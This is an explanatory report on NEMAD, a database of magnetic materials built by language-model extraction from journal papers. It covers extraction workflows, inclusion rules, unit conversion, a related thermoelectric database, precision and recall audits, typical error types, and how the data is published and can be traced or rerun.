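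- **Methods:** "We prepared samples with *x* = 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4."
- **X-ray results:** "The undoped sample is orthorhombic, with space group *Pnma*. The others are rhombohedral, with space group *R*3̄*c*."
- **Magnetic results:** "The undoped sample is antiferromagnetic below 140 K. Curie temperatures of the others are in the table. At 5 K, the *x* = 0.3 sample has a coercivity of 50 Oe."
- **Discussion:** "For comparison, La₀.₇Ca₀.₃MnO₃ has a Curie temperature of about 250 K."

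The table has three rows:

| *x* | Curie temperature (K) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 305 |
| 0.3 | 365 |
| 0.4 | 370 |

GPT-4o should return four records, one for each composition. Itani and colleagues call this output a list of dictionaries, where a dictionary is a set of named fields and values. The record for *x* = 0.3 might look like this, with "null" for a missing value and some of the empty fields left out:

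```
{
  "Material_Chemical_Composition": "La0.7Sr0.3MnO3",
  "Curie": 365,
  "Neel": null,
  "Crystal_Structure": "rhombohedral",
  "Space_Group": "R-3c",
  "Coercivity": 50,
  "Experimental": "Yes"
}
```

The model has to combine five parts of the paper to fill in this short record. The title gives the elements, the methods section the value of *x*, and the table the Curie temperature. The coercivity comes from a sentence in the magnetic results. The structure comes from a sentence that refers to "the others" without mentioning *x* = 0.3.

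All four records, once the program has turned them into rows, would look like this:

| Composition | Curie (K) | Néel (K) | Crystal structure | Space group | Coercivity (Oe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMnO₃ | – | 140 | orthorhombic | *Pnma* | – |
| La₀.₈Sr₀.₂MnO₃ | 305 | – | rhombohedral | *R*3̄*c* | – |
| La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ | 365 | – | rhombohedral | *R*3̄*c* | 50 |
| La₀.₆Sr₀.₄MnO₃ | 370 | – | rhombohedral | *R*3̄*c* | – |

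The calcium compound should not be in the list, because its temperature comes from someone else's paper.

To train models on composition, Itani and colleagues convert each formula into the share of atoms that belong to each element. La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ has five atoms per formula unit, so lanthanum's share is 0.7/5, or 0.14, and strontium's is 0.06. A less careful extraction might produce a single record with the formula "La1-xSrxMnO3" and a Curie temperature of "305–370 K". A human reader would understand this record, but a program can't calculate either share without a value for *x*, so the record can't be used for training.

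Some temperatures in NEMAD seem to be ranges, because Itani and colleagues describe replacing a range with its midpoint before training. Using the midpoint is reasonable if a single sample loses its magnetism gradually. But the range in this example covers a series of compositions, and its midpoint of 337.5 K is about 30 K off for each of the three ferromagnetic samples.

### Which records become entries?

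A language model can extract a composition without finding much else about it, which is why the team required a transition temperature in 2024.

The table applies that rule and a wider one to some invented records. Mahata and Priefer describe the wider rule, which accepts records that have a transition temperature or at least one magnetic property.

| Record | What the paper reports | 2024 rule | Wider rule |
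|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium manganite | Curie temperature, coercivity | keep | keep |
| Iron-silicon alloy | Coercivity, magnetization | discard | keep |
| Neodymium-iron-boron magnet | Coercivity, remanence | discard | keep |
| New oxide | Lattice parameters only | discard | discard |

The 2024 rule keeps one of these four records, and the wider rule keeps three without a single additional article.

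The rule matters most for permanent magnets. The Curie temperature of neodymium-iron-boron has been known since the 1980s, so engineers who improve the material have little reason to measure it again. They report the coercivity and remanence, which they are trying to raise. The 2024 rule would have excluded many of these papers from a database meant to help find better permanent magnets.

However, the wider rule makes the total number of entries a poorer guide to how useful the database is. A row that contains only a coercivity doesn't help someone who wants to predict Curie temperatures. If the 2025 release followed the wider rule, the number of transition temperatures may have grown much less than the number of entries. Users can correct for this by keeping only the rows with a temperature.

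A row without a transition temperature is also hard to classify, because the magnetic labels in the 2024 release depend on that temperature. Later versions may have a separate field for the type of magnet. Burganova and colleagues list magnetic ordering among the 19 features in their copy of NEMAD, and the file that Mahata and Priefer used has 27 columns for different magnetic classes. The fifteen fields in the 2024 release include neither. The simplest explanation is that the team later added a question about the type of magnetic order, although users could have worked out some of the labels themselves.

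### Did the 2025 release include scanned papers?

Many older papers aren't available as XML, only as scanned images of printed pages. Leaving them out is a serious loss for a database of magnetic materials, because physicists measured many of the basic compounds decades ago and nobody has had much reason to repeat the measurements.

A scanned page has to be converted to text before a language model can extract data from it. Older optical character recognition programs identify letters mainly by their shapes. Chemical formulas are difficult for them because the subscripts are small and one wrong character can change the substance. Co₂MnSi is a magnetic compound of cobalt, manganese and silicon, but if the "o" is read as a capital, the cobalt becomes carbon and oxygen. A newer model that processes both images and text can use the rest of the page to work out that the paper is about cobalt,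 but it may also change an unusual formula that was right.

Two sources suggest that the team did process scans for the 2025 release. Mahata and Priefer write that NEMAD draws on "scientific articles and historical sources". In the university's announcement, Potier reports Zang's view that the project's language model could be useful well beyond the project, for example in "converting images to modern rich text format", which could help libraries modernize their holdings. That would be a strange example to choose if the project had involved no such conversion. Still, neither Mahata and Priefer nor Potier states outright that NEMAD contains data from scanned papers.

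It is even less clear which model would have done this. The university's announcement mentions neither GPT-4o, which extracted the data for the 2024 release from text, nor Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model that accepts images and became generally available in February 2025. Gemini would have been a sensible choice for transcribing many old pages, and it may have converted the scans while GPT-4o extracted the properties. This is only an inference, though, and GPT-4o also accepts images, so the team wouldn't have needed a second model.

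New publishers and old papers may also have added entries. In 2024, Itani and colleagues said they wanted to add publishers other than Elsevier, such as the American Physical Society. The 2025 release has 40,867 more entries, but how many came from either source isn't documented.

### Putting values into the same units

Authors report measurements in many different units, so the NEMAD team had to convert the values to the units the database uses. The description of the 2024 release doesn't explain how. The team may have told GPT-4o to convert the values, or used a separate program afterward.

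Some conversions are simple, such as adding about 273 to turn degrees Celsius into kelvin.

Magnetization is much harder, because NEMAD records it per unit of volume and experimenters often report it per unit of mass. It is easier to weigh a powder than to measure how much space its grains fill. The usual unit for such measurements is the emu per gram, where the emu is an older unit of magnetic moment. The conversion is

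*M* (in A/m) = 1,000 × density (in g/cm³) × *M* (in emu/g)

Suppose a paper reports 50 emu/g for a nickel ferrite powder. The density of nickel ferrite is about 5.4 g/cm³, so the magnetization is 270,000 A/m. If the program copied 50 into the column, the value would be too low by a factor of 5,400.

Density isn't one of the fifteen fields, and many papers don't report it. A program could calculate it from the formula and the size of the unit cell, but only if it also had the number of atoms in the cell. A language model might have learned the density of a common compound like nickel ferrite from its training data, but its value for a new compound would be a guess. Users of the magnetization column should therefore check some of the values against the original papers.

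Two other columns are ambiguous even when the numbers are right. The magnetic moment is listed in Bohr magnetons, but it could be per atom or per formula unit. For magnetite, Fe₃O₄, the moment is about 4 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, or 1.3 per iron atom. Susceptibility has no unit in the team's list of fields. Physicists report it per volume, per gram or per mole, and these numbers are not comparable.

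Formulas need similar treatment. BaFe₂O₄ and Ba(FeO₂)₂ are the same composition, but a program that compares them letter by letter will count them as two. Schoener and colleagues avoided this by using pymatgen, a free software library for materials science, to standardize every formula before matching NEMAD to a database of crystal structures. Burganova and colleagues also found that NEMAD needed extensive cleaning before they could train models on it. Users have therefore done much of the work of making the values consistent.

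### Using the same workflow for thermoelectric materials

The team soon applied the method to thermoelectrics, which produce a voltage when one side is hotter than the other and can therefore turn waste heat from an engine or a factory into electricity. *Large Language Model-Driven Database for Thermoelectric Materials* (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2025) describes a database of 7,123 such compounds, which the team also publishes through the NEMAD website.

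The standard measure of a thermoelectric is its figure of merit,

*ZT* = *S*²*σT* / *κ*

where *S* is the Seebeck coefficient (the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference), *σ* is the electrical conductivity, *κ* is the thermal conductivity and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. A good thermoelectric conducts electricity well and heat badly. For example, a material with *S* = 200 microvolts per kelvin, *σ* = 100,000 siemens per meter and *κ* = 1.5 watts per meter-kelvin has a *ZT* of 0.8 at 300 K.

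The first steps were nearly the same as for NEMAD. The team searched Elsevier journals for "Thermoelectric", "Seebeck Coefficient" and "Figure of Merit", collected about 20,000 DOIs, downloaded the articles as XML and converted the text and tables. A language model then returned a JSON record for each material. The table shows the main differences.

| | NEMAD, 2024 release | Thermoelectric database |
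|---|---|---|
| DOIs collected | about 40,000 | about 20,000 |
| Model named | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Size | 26,706 entries | 7,123 compounds |
| Number of fields | 15 | 18 |
| Temperature of each measurement | no | yes, where reported |
| Form of the sample | no | yes (bulk, thin film or nanostructured, for example) |
| Unit conversion | not described | cleaning program |

The new fields fill two gaps in NEMAD. A Seebeck coefficient is hard to interpret without the temperature at which it was measured, so the database records a separate temperature for each of the five thermoelectric properties. It also records the form of the sample, because a thin film can behave differently from a solid block of the same compound.

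Itani and colleagues say they wrote a program to convert all the values in this database to the same units. Unit mistakes can cause large errors. Many papers give electrical conductivity in siemens per centimeter, and the material in the example would measure 1,000 in that unit. If that value were entered as 1,000 siemens per meter, the calculated *ZT* would drop from 0.8 to 0.008, making a promising material look like a poor one.

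Thermoelectric data are easier to check than magnetic data because formulas link the properties. Magnetic data mostly lack such links; no formula connects a Curie temperature to a coercivity, for example. The thermoelectric database includes *S*, *σ* and the power factor, which is *S*²*σ*. If an entry has all three at the same temperature, a user can calculate the power factor and compare it with the recorded one. A large difference means that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

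About 66% of the thermoelectric records come from experimental papers and the rest from theoretical ones, so the yes/no field for experiments matters more here than in NEMAD, which the team built from experimental articles. Most Seebeck coefficients in the database lie between −200 and 500 microvolts per kelvin, but a few reach 3,000, and most of the very high ones come from calculations. A user who searched for the highest values without filtering out theoretical records would mainly find predictions rather than measurements.

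The median *ZT* is 0.72, and the highest values are around 4. The database is smaller than an earlier one that Sierepeklis and Cole built with ChemDataExtractor, which has about 10,641 thermoelectric compounds. Itani and colleagues argue that theirs is more useful in other ways, because the earlier database has no crystal structures and doesn't clearly separate experiments from calculations.

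## How accurate is the extraction, and how was it checked?

The two usual measures of an extraction program are precision (how much of its output is correct) and recall (how much of the available data it found).

The invented paper on lanthanum strontium manganites, which reports four compositions, makes a convenient test. Suppose that a program extracts three of them and takes one temperature from the wrong row of the table:

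| Composition | Temperature in the paper | Temperature extracted |
|---|---|---|
| LaMnO₃ | 140 K | 140 K |
| La₀.₈Sr₀.₂MnO₃ | 305 K | 305 K |
| La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃ | 365 K | 370 K |
| La₀.₆Sr₀.₄MnO₃ | 370 K | – |

Suppose also that it gets the crystal structure and space group of all three right. Two of the three extracted records are then completely correct, so the precision is 67%. The paper contains four records, so the recall is 50%.

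Precision and recall can also be calculated by field. Leaving coercivity aside, each record has four fields: composition, temperature, crystal structure and space group. The program extracted 12 fields and got 11 right, a precision of 92%. The paper has 16 fields, so the recall is 69%. Since the same output can score differently by field and by entry, a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted. Whole entries matter more for training a model, because the model learns from the composition and the temperature together.

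Many evaluations combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the whole records in the example, F1 is 0.57. A program can't get a high F1 by extracting so little that it misses most of the data, or by extracting indiscriminately.

*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) argues that low precision is worse than low recall. Low recall makes a database smaller, but low precision adds wrong values that go unnoticed until someone checks them independently.

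### What did the first audit measure?

GPTArticleExtractor selected 4,639 of its 22,120 articles as reporting magnetic materials. Zhang and colleagues compared the output for these articles with the originals and sorted it into five groups. The article counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| What the article yielded | Share | Articles (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and transition temperature | 44.5% | 2,064 |
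| Structure only | 15.5% | 719 |
| Temperature only | 20.4% | 946 |
| Theoretical results only | 2.8% | 130 |
| Nothing relevant | 16.8% | 779 |

The team kept 2,035 entries, nearly all of the top group, and reported an accuracy of 83.2%, which is 100% minus the 16.8% of articles that were irrelevant. By this measure, an article counts as a success even if half of the information was missing or the article was purely theoretical, although the team discarded the theoretical ones. The 83.2% therefore measures how well the workflow picked out articles about magnetic materials. The figure is 44% if success means an entry good enough for the database.

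Neither number measures how often an extracted temperature was wrong. The manual comparison should have removed most mistakes from the finished database, but the team doesn't report how many values it corrected or threw out, so the workflow's precision before that comparison is unknown.

Many of the articles excluded during the manual review were published before about 2012. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model understands recent articles better. They may be right, but the review also excluded articles with incomplete information, and older articles might be less likely to report a space group.

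### How much did the first workflow miss?

To find out, the team took 100 random articles that the workflow had not selected, and found that 13 met the criteria for the database. The rest is arithmetic:

- Articles not selected: 22,120 − 4,639 = 17,481
- Suitable articles among them: 13% of 17,481 ≈ 2,270
- Recall: 2,035 / (2,035 + 2,270) ≈ 47%

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the workflow missed about 2,000 articles, which would mean it found about half of the articles it was meant to find (a recall of 50%).

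A sample of 100 is small, so the 13% could be some way off. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 13 out of 100, the interval runs from about 8% to 21%. That means between 1,360 and 3,670 missed articles, and a recall between 36% and 60%.

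The calculation assumes that the team drew its sample from all 17,481 articles, applied the same criteria as before, and would have got one entry from each suitable article. Because of the last assumption, an article on five compositions counts as found even if the program extracted only one of them, so recall for materials was probably lower than recall for articles.

About 1,665 articles yielded only a structure or only a temperature. In some of them, the missing information was presumably in the paper, perhaps in a table that the workflow couldn't use. If that were true of all of them, recall would fall to 34%.

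### The check of the 2024 release

For NEMAD, Itani and colleagues compared 200 randomly chosen records with their source papers and reported a precision of 97%. Court and Cole also checked 200 records from their 2018 database and got 73%. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear whether the 97% is the share of correct records or of correct fields.

If the accuracy figure counts records, 194 of the 200 checked were right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.94 to 0.99. The best estimate is then that about 800 of the 26,706 entries are wrong, though anything from 370 to 1,700 is reasonably consistent with the sample.

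If it counts fields, fewer entries are completely correct. Take an entry with five filled fields, each with a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

so about one entry in seven would contain a mistake. In a database of 26,706 such entries, that is around 3,800.

Errors in the same entry are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A model that confuses two samples may get the temperature, the space group and the coercivity all wrong. The share of entries without errors is somewhere between 85%, if no entry has more than one error, and 97%, if errors always occur together.

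Accuracy averaged over all fields is also a poor guide to accuracy in the rarely filled ones. If one record in ten has a magnetization, for example, a sample of 200 records contains only about 20 magnetization values. If 10% of the magnetization values in the database were wrong, the team would still have about a 12% chance of finding no errors among those 20. Magnetization needs the hardest unit conversion in the database, so it is one of the fields where a separate check would be most useful.

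Itani and colleagues give no recall in the main text. GPTArticleExtractor's recall of roughly one half can't be used as an estimate for NEMAD, which used a better model and drew on whole articles and tables. Measuring recall takes more work than measuring precision, because someone has to read whole articles and list everything the program should have found.

### Has anyone checked the 2025 release?

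The 2025 release has no documented precision or recall for its data extraction. The 90% accuracy mentioned in its published summary is that of a machine-learning model that classifies materials as ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or non-magnetic, not the accuracy of the extraction.

One hint of a check comes from Lu (2026). In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu writes that people who built databases with language models, if they checked them at all, had a second language model read the same sentences. Lu's example is a database of magnetic materials, which may be NEMAD. Lu gives no results from the check and doesn't say which entries it covered.

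The 0.97 from 2024 shouldn't be assumed to apply to the larger release. If the team added scanned papers, new publishers or another model, any of these could have changed the error rate. This would be fairly easy to check. A random sample of 500 entries would estimate a precision of 97% to within about 1.5 percentage points, even in a database of 67,573, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample size.

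In the meantime, the evidence is indirect and comes from people who have used NEMAD. Burganova and colleagues found that in many entries the material's name was mixed with comments about how the sample was made, its particle size or its isotopes. They removed these comments and discarded inconsistent records, and warn that omissions and extraction errors can't be ruled out.

Schoener and colleagues unintentionally tested NEMAD's space groups when they matched its entries to known crystal structures. Requiring the space group to agree as well as the formula eliminated more than half of the matches, leaving 5,147 with Néel temperatures and 3,821 with Curie temperatures. The share eliminated is not an error rate, because many NEMAD entries have no space group to compare, and many compounds have several crystal structures, only one of which belongs to the sample in question.

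### What kinds of errors are likely?

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) classifies extraction errors by the traces they leave in the data, because those traces determine which check can detect them. The table applies this idea to magnetic materials, with invented examples.

| Error | Example | What could catch it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
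| Value paired with the wrong material | 793 K recorded for NiFe₂O₄ instead of CoFe₂O₄ | Comparison with other papers on the compound | Errors in compounds that only one paper reports |
| Wrong unit | A Curie temperature of 92 °C recorded as 92 K | Physical limits, comparison with other papers | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Calculated value taken as measured | A simulated Curie temperature from a mostly experimental paper | A second reading of the text around the value | Tables of predictions that aren't labeled as such |
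| Garbled formula | "LaMnO₃ 50 nm powder" in the composition field | A program that parses chemical formulas | "CO₂MnSi" for Co₂MnSi, since both are valid formulas |
| Invented value | A coercivity that isn't in the paper | A search for the number in the text | A number that is in the paper for another reason |

**Wrong pairings** are probably the most important errors. Manoj and colleagues used GPT-4o, the model behind NEMAD's 2024 release, to extract electro-optic coefficients, which describe how much a voltage changes a crystal's refractive index. In one of their tests, nearly half of the wrong results were correct numbers entered in the wrong field. The equivalent in NEMAD would be a Curie-Weiss temperature in the Curie temperature column.

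Lu gives two examples of extraction errors involving superconductors, which lose their electrical resistance below a transition temperature. In a paragraph that gave the temperatures of two compounds, the extraction model assigned magnesium diboride's 39 K to a copper oxide. It also recorded 109 K for iron selenide, which becomes superconducting at about 8 K. The 109 K was for a single layer of iron selenide on another crystal. The sentence contained both the name and the number, so a program that checks only whether they appear together would accept this record.

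Extraction models can also pick up wrong materials from reference lists. Of the 19,576 records that Lu's extraction model proposed, 8,076 named a substance that isn't a superconductor, a mistake that Lu considers typical of a model reading a reference list. The NEMAD team avoided most of this risk by leaving the references out.

**Unit errors** often make a value wrong by a recognizable factor, such as 10 or 1,000. Manoj and colleagues' first program changed the unit label without converting the number. *ORCHID* (2026), which covers thermodynamic data, describes a subtler case in which papers reported energies per formula unit but the database labeled them as per atom. NEMAD's magnetic moments have the same ambiguity.

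Comparing entries with physical limits can reveal the worst errors. Cobalt has the highest Curie temperature of any element, about 1,390 K, so an entry of 2,000 K should be rechecked. The structural fields can also be checked against each other. The space group *Pnma* is always orthorhombic, so if an entry lists it with a cubic crystal structure, one of the two fields must be wrong. This check would work even for a compound that appears only once.

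**Calculated values** are harder to spot because the extraction is correct. Lu had another language model read the source papers of 500 records, and it judged 38 of the transition temperatures to be calculated. NEMAD had marked 23 of these as calculated and stored the other 15 as measurements. Its yes/no field for experiments describes the whole article, so a paper that both measures and simulates a Curie temperature would get a "yes" for both values.

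**Invented values** seem to be rare when the model is given the paper. Manoj and colleagues found no confirmed case, although they held back three values because the number wasn't in the quoted passage. Lu's program required a matching quote for every value and rejected 644,438 for lack of one. Lu's explanation for the large number of rejections is that most papers don't report most of the properties on the list.

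Language models invent more when they answer from memory. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials, with supporting citations. When the model had no access to papers, a quarter of the answers they could check cited titles that matched no indexed paper. Its overall score was 0.548 out of 1, compared with 0.839 when it could search for and read papers.

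Some errors don't fit any of these categories. Lu's database listed one compound's transition temperature as 40 K when the paper said it was above 40 K. It listed another's as 6.5 K when the films were not superconducting down to 6.5 K. Physicists write similar sentences about frustrated magnets, which may show no magnetic order at the lowest temperature measured. A model could easily record that temperature as the Néel temperature.

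Lu stores the sentence each value came from, so anyone can check a record in a few seconds. NEMAD's fifteen fields include the DOI but not the source sentence. To check a Curie temperature, a user has to open the paper, which may be behind a paywall, and search for the number.

### Why errors collect at the top

Errors matter most among the highest values, because people searching for better materials look at those first. A misplaced decimal point can make an ordinary material look like a record-breaker. In a simulated dataset with known errors, Manoj and colleagues found that 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning.

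Lu found the same pattern with calculated values. They make up 5.9% of the database's records by its own labels, but 41% of those with a transition temperature of 250 K or more. The highest temperature listed for any copper oxide, 175 K, is a number from a theoretical scaling argument, not a real transition temperature.

NEMAD could have a precision of 97% overall and still be much less reliable for its highest Curie temperatures. The random sample of 200 can't rule this out, because it would have included only a few of those values.

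Checking extreme values first is therefore a good use of a curator's time, as long as nobody deletes them automatically. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes this for cold spray, a process that builds up metal by firing powder at a surface. Statistical outliers led its curators to relabel 32 articles by hand, which corrected 128 experiments, added 54 and removed 13. But one of the outliers was correct: a sample of pure aluminum had stretched by 60.3% before breaking, compared with an average of 4.7%, because the researchers had given it an extra treatment.

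### How well do language models do on similar tasks?

NEMAD's 0.97 is a little higher than usual. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* reports precision and recall between the high 80s and mid-90s percent for some of the best systems. It also notes that the field has few standard tests, so the scores are hard to compare.

Reported accuracy varies widely with the task. *Material Database Agent* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of bulk moduli, which measure how strongly a material resists compression. Chong and Colindres (2026) set a much harder test in *LitXBench*. They collected 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys and asked models to reconstruct whole experiments, including how each sample was made and what its microstructure looked like.

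| Evaluation | Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Material Database Agent* | Bulk moduli from text | GPT-4 (2024 result) | precision 90.8%, recall 87.7% |
| *Material Database Agent* | Same test | Claude Opus 4.6 | precision 99.2%, recall 100% |
| Chong and Colindres | Alloy compositions | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | F1 0.94–0.99 |
| Chong and Colindres | One mechanical property at a time | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | F1 0.88–0.95 |
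| Chong and Colindres | Whole experiments | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | F1 up to 0.80 |
| Lu | Superconductors, after automatic filtering | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 93.4% with the right value and material |
| Manoj and colleagues | Electro-optic coefficients | GPT-4o | precision 0.51, recall 0.48 |

The bulk modulus results show how much the models improved in about two years. GPT-4o came out near the start of that period, so a team repeating the extraction today could expect fewer errors.

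Lu's 93.4% comes from the same 500 records. Its 95% interval is 90.9% to 95.3%, and a check by a second model, given the same papers, produced 91.8%. Both judges were DeepSeek language models, so they may miss some of the same errors. The 93.4% is also the precision after strict filtering, which reduced thousands of proposed records to 3,137. NEMAD's 2024 release reached a similar or better figure, though its published description mentions no comparable filter. Either transition temperatures of magnets are easier to extract, or the two checks were not equally strict.

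Manoj and colleagues used the same model as the NEMAD team but got a precision of only 0.51 when they compared their results with 303 values that people had read from 16 papers. A value counted as correct only if the number, the direction in the crystal, the mechanical conditions and other details were all right. In an earlier run, the precision of the numbers alone was 0.74. A Curie temperature has fewer labels to get wrong, so 0.97 is believable for the temperatures in NEMAD. It is harder to believe for coercivity or magnetization, where more depends on the sample and the unit.

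Chong and Colindres also found that models overlook information that a paper gives indirectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed a feature of two alloys because the paper described it only as "also seen in the other two". The phrase "the others" in the invented manganite paper poses the same difficulty.

Their main criticism is that a program should make one record per sample, not one per composition, because researchers often make several samples of the same composition in different ways. One of their papers describes two alloys with identical formulas, pressed into shape at different pressures. A program that makes one record per composition has to merge them or drop one. The criticism applies directly to NEMAD, because its team asked for one record per composition. A paper that compares five heat treatments of the same alloy might therefore contribute only one coercivity value to the database.

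### Tables and figures

Only a minority of the data in papers appears in simple sentences. Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, read 200 random papers and recorded where each band gap appeared. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to start conducting in a semiconductor. They found 43 in sentences with one material and one value, 96 in sentences with several, 70 that required information from another sentence, and 82 in tables. A value could fall into two of these groups.

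They then tested five extraction tools, including ChemDataExtractor and the BERT workflow. Only two could use tables, and none of the tests covered figures. Ning and colleagues call the precision encouraging but say completeness fell short of expectations.

The NEMAD team avoided much of the problem by converting tables to text. Chong and Colindres did the same, so their scores include data from tables. Reading a table or graph from an image is harder. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested models on materials science questions with images. The models answered 66.5% correctly when the image was a data table and 31.1% when it was a graph of a material's properties. Misreading the image caused about 69% of the errors.

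Newer models can do useful work with graphs. *Material Database Agent* used a model called GLM 5V Turbo to extract 828 rows of data from papers for which the original dataset had 789. The extra rows could be false results or data that the original curators missed, so the count alone doesn't show that the program did better.

Adding images can also make a database worse. When Manoj and colleagues had their program read images of the pages as well as the text, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43, but precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38, and they decided not to use the images. Any release of NEMAD that includes scanned papers could have the same problem, because those papers are available only as images.

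The main difficulty with graphs may be matching each curve to its sample, rather than reading the numbers. Katsura, Mato and colleagues, who have spent years collecting data from published plots, consider fully automatic methods promising but not yet ready for practical use (*Development of LLM-assisted data curation tools for the Starrydata materials science database*, 2025). They still rely on human curators, who spend less time tracing a curve than working out which sample it belongs to. For example, a plot of magnetization against temperature may label its curves only "S1", "S2" and "S3", and the composition and heat treatment of S3 may be several pages away.

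## How is the database made public, and on what terms?

NEMAD has a public website, nemad.org. In September 2024, Itani and colleagues wrote that users can explore the database there, look up each material's properties and retrieve the data directly. They also promised to keep adding to it. Their poster on the same release has a code that opens the site on a phone. It also has the label "Material Detail", which suggests that each material has its own page.

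Training a model takes thousands of entries at once, and outside researchers have obtained them. In early 2026, Schoener and colleagues matched NEMAD to crystal structures in bulk, and in October 2026 Mahata and Priefer wrote that they had selected their records from "publicly released" data. It is unclear how either group got its copy. The site may offer a download, the team may share files on request, or the researchers may have used a program to copy the pages one by one. It is also unclear whether the site requires an account, has an interface for other programs, or lets visitors run the team's prediction models.

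The web address of the team's first database is more confusing. In January 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave MagneticMaterials.org as "our website". But *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (Nieves, Arapan and colleagues, 2019) had already described the same address as a repository of databases made with ChemDataExtractor, the toolkit behind Court and Cole's 2018 database. Court and Cole worked at Cambridge and were not part of the New Hampshire team.

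Neither paper explains the overlap. The simplest explanation is that the first owners let the address lapse and the New Hampshire team registered it, but one of the papers could also contain an error. Either way, a link to MagneticMaterials.org in an older paper may not lead to the database its authors used.

### Tracing a value to its paper

The DOI is the most important field in each entry for anyone who wants to check a number. Entering it in the DOI Foundation's online lookup opens the publisher's page for the article, even if the journal has since moved to another website.

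Suppose a user wants to check an entry for cobalt ferrite, CoFe₂O₄. The user opens the article, searches it for the formula and each number, and then reads the methods section to see which samples the authors made and how they measured them. The entry and article in this table are invented.

| Field | Value in the entry | What the user finds in the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 793 K | A remark in the discussion that bulk cobalt ferrite has this Curie temperature, with a reference to an older paper | Right number, wrong source |
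| Coercivity | 1,200 Oe | This value for grains of 20 nanometers at room temperature, and 600 Oe for a second sample after strong heating | Right for one of two samples |
| Magnetization | 65 A/m | 65 emu/g | Wrong unit; should be about 345,000 A/m |

Only the magnetization is wrong, and it needs converting using cobalt ferrite's density of about 5.3 grams per cubic centimeter. The check also shows that the Curie temperature isn't a new measurement, so counting it alongside the older paper would count the same experiment twice. The coercivity is usable if the user notes the grain size.

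Users can correct a private copy of the database, but it is unclear whether the team has a procedure for accepting corrections. Corrections are also hard to track, because the fifteen fields in the 2024 release don't include an ID number for each entry, and several entries can share a DOI. A list of corrections should therefore give the DOI, composition, field, old value and new value for each one, so that the user can reapply them to a later release.

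The first part of a DOI shows which publisher registered it. Elsevier's DOIs usually start with 10.1016 and the American Physical Society's with 10.1103. Anyone with the full 2025 release could count these prefixes to estimate how many entries came from publishers other than Elsevier, and look up publication years to see how many came from old papers. Crossref, which registers most DOIs for journal articles, also publishes a free list of retracted papers, so a short program could find any NEMAD entries that depend on them.

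Without the DOI column, users can't trace a record back to its paper. Mahata and Priefer worked from an encoded file that had numbers in place of formulas and no source identifiers. They point out that they couldn't test their models on papers left out of training, because they couldn't tell which records came from the same paper. They also couldn't look up a sample's heat treatment or the temperature of a measurement.

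### Code, prompts and versions

The first workflow is better documented than the second. Zhang and colleagues give the full wording of all six prompts, name the models, state the chunk size and include a flowchart. They don't name a repository for the code, but a competent programmer could write a similar program from the description.

In their account of how they built NEMAD, Itani and colleagues quote one question, the one about composition. They describe the XML parser and the example output in the prompt but don't reproduce them there. Their supplementary material gives details of the check on 200 records. It is unclear whether the team has released record-by-record results from that check, which would show whether the 97% precision counts whole records or single fields. It is also unclear whether they have released GPT-4o's raw answers, which would show what the model returned before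 the team discarded records without a transition temperature.

It is also unclear which license covers the data. People can get "publicly available" data, but they need the license to know whether they may redistribute it, publish a corrected version or use it in a commercial product. *Nature Communications* requires articles to state where readers can find the data and any custom code, so the team's article there is the first place to look.

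Other teams have released more. Nieves and colleagues built Novamag, a database for designing permanent magnets with little or no rare-earth content, and published the code for the website and the program that loads the data. Visitors can filter the materials by space group, saturation magnetization and several other properties. But much of the data came from the project's own calculations, so the team had fewer publishers' rights to consider.

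NEMAD's versions are hard to tell apart. For example, it is unclear which one Burganova and colleagues used for their work on frustrated magnets. If each release had a version number and stayed available, they could have cited the one they used, and others could repeat their cleaning steps and be sure of starting from the same rows.

### What would it take to rerun the extraction?

Someone who wanted to build the 2024 release again would need:

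- the full list of about 40,000 DOIs, including articles that produced no entries
- permission to download those articles, most of them in XML
- the parser that converted them to text
- every prompt, with its example output
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the rules for converting units and discarding records

The published database supplies only part of the first item. Its DOI column lists the articles that produced entries, but not those in which the model found nothing usable. A critic would most want to see the missing articles, because some may contain data the model missed. Repeating the keyword search wouldn't recover the list exactly, because journals have published many more articles since 2024.

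The model is a different problem, because OpenAI controls it. The company shut down the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, eight months after the team described its first workflow. The name "GPT-4o" doesn't identify a single version, since OpenAI released dated versions in May, August and November 2024. The first two came out before the team announced NEMAD. Even one fixed version can give slightly different answers when it processes the same article twice.

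An exact rerun may therefore be impossible, but it is also less useful than it sounds, because a group with the same articles could instead run a newer model on them and have a person read the papers where the two sets of results disagree. The model would cost roughly $2,300 for all the articles by the earlier estimate, which is unlikely to stop anyone. A group that wanted others to be able to repeat its work could use a model with downloadable weights and archive a copy.

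Users can still check an entry after the model that extracted it is withdrawn. They can compare a Curie temperature with the original paper without knowing which program extracted it. This is one advantage of a database of extracted values over a chatbot that answers questions about magnets from memory.

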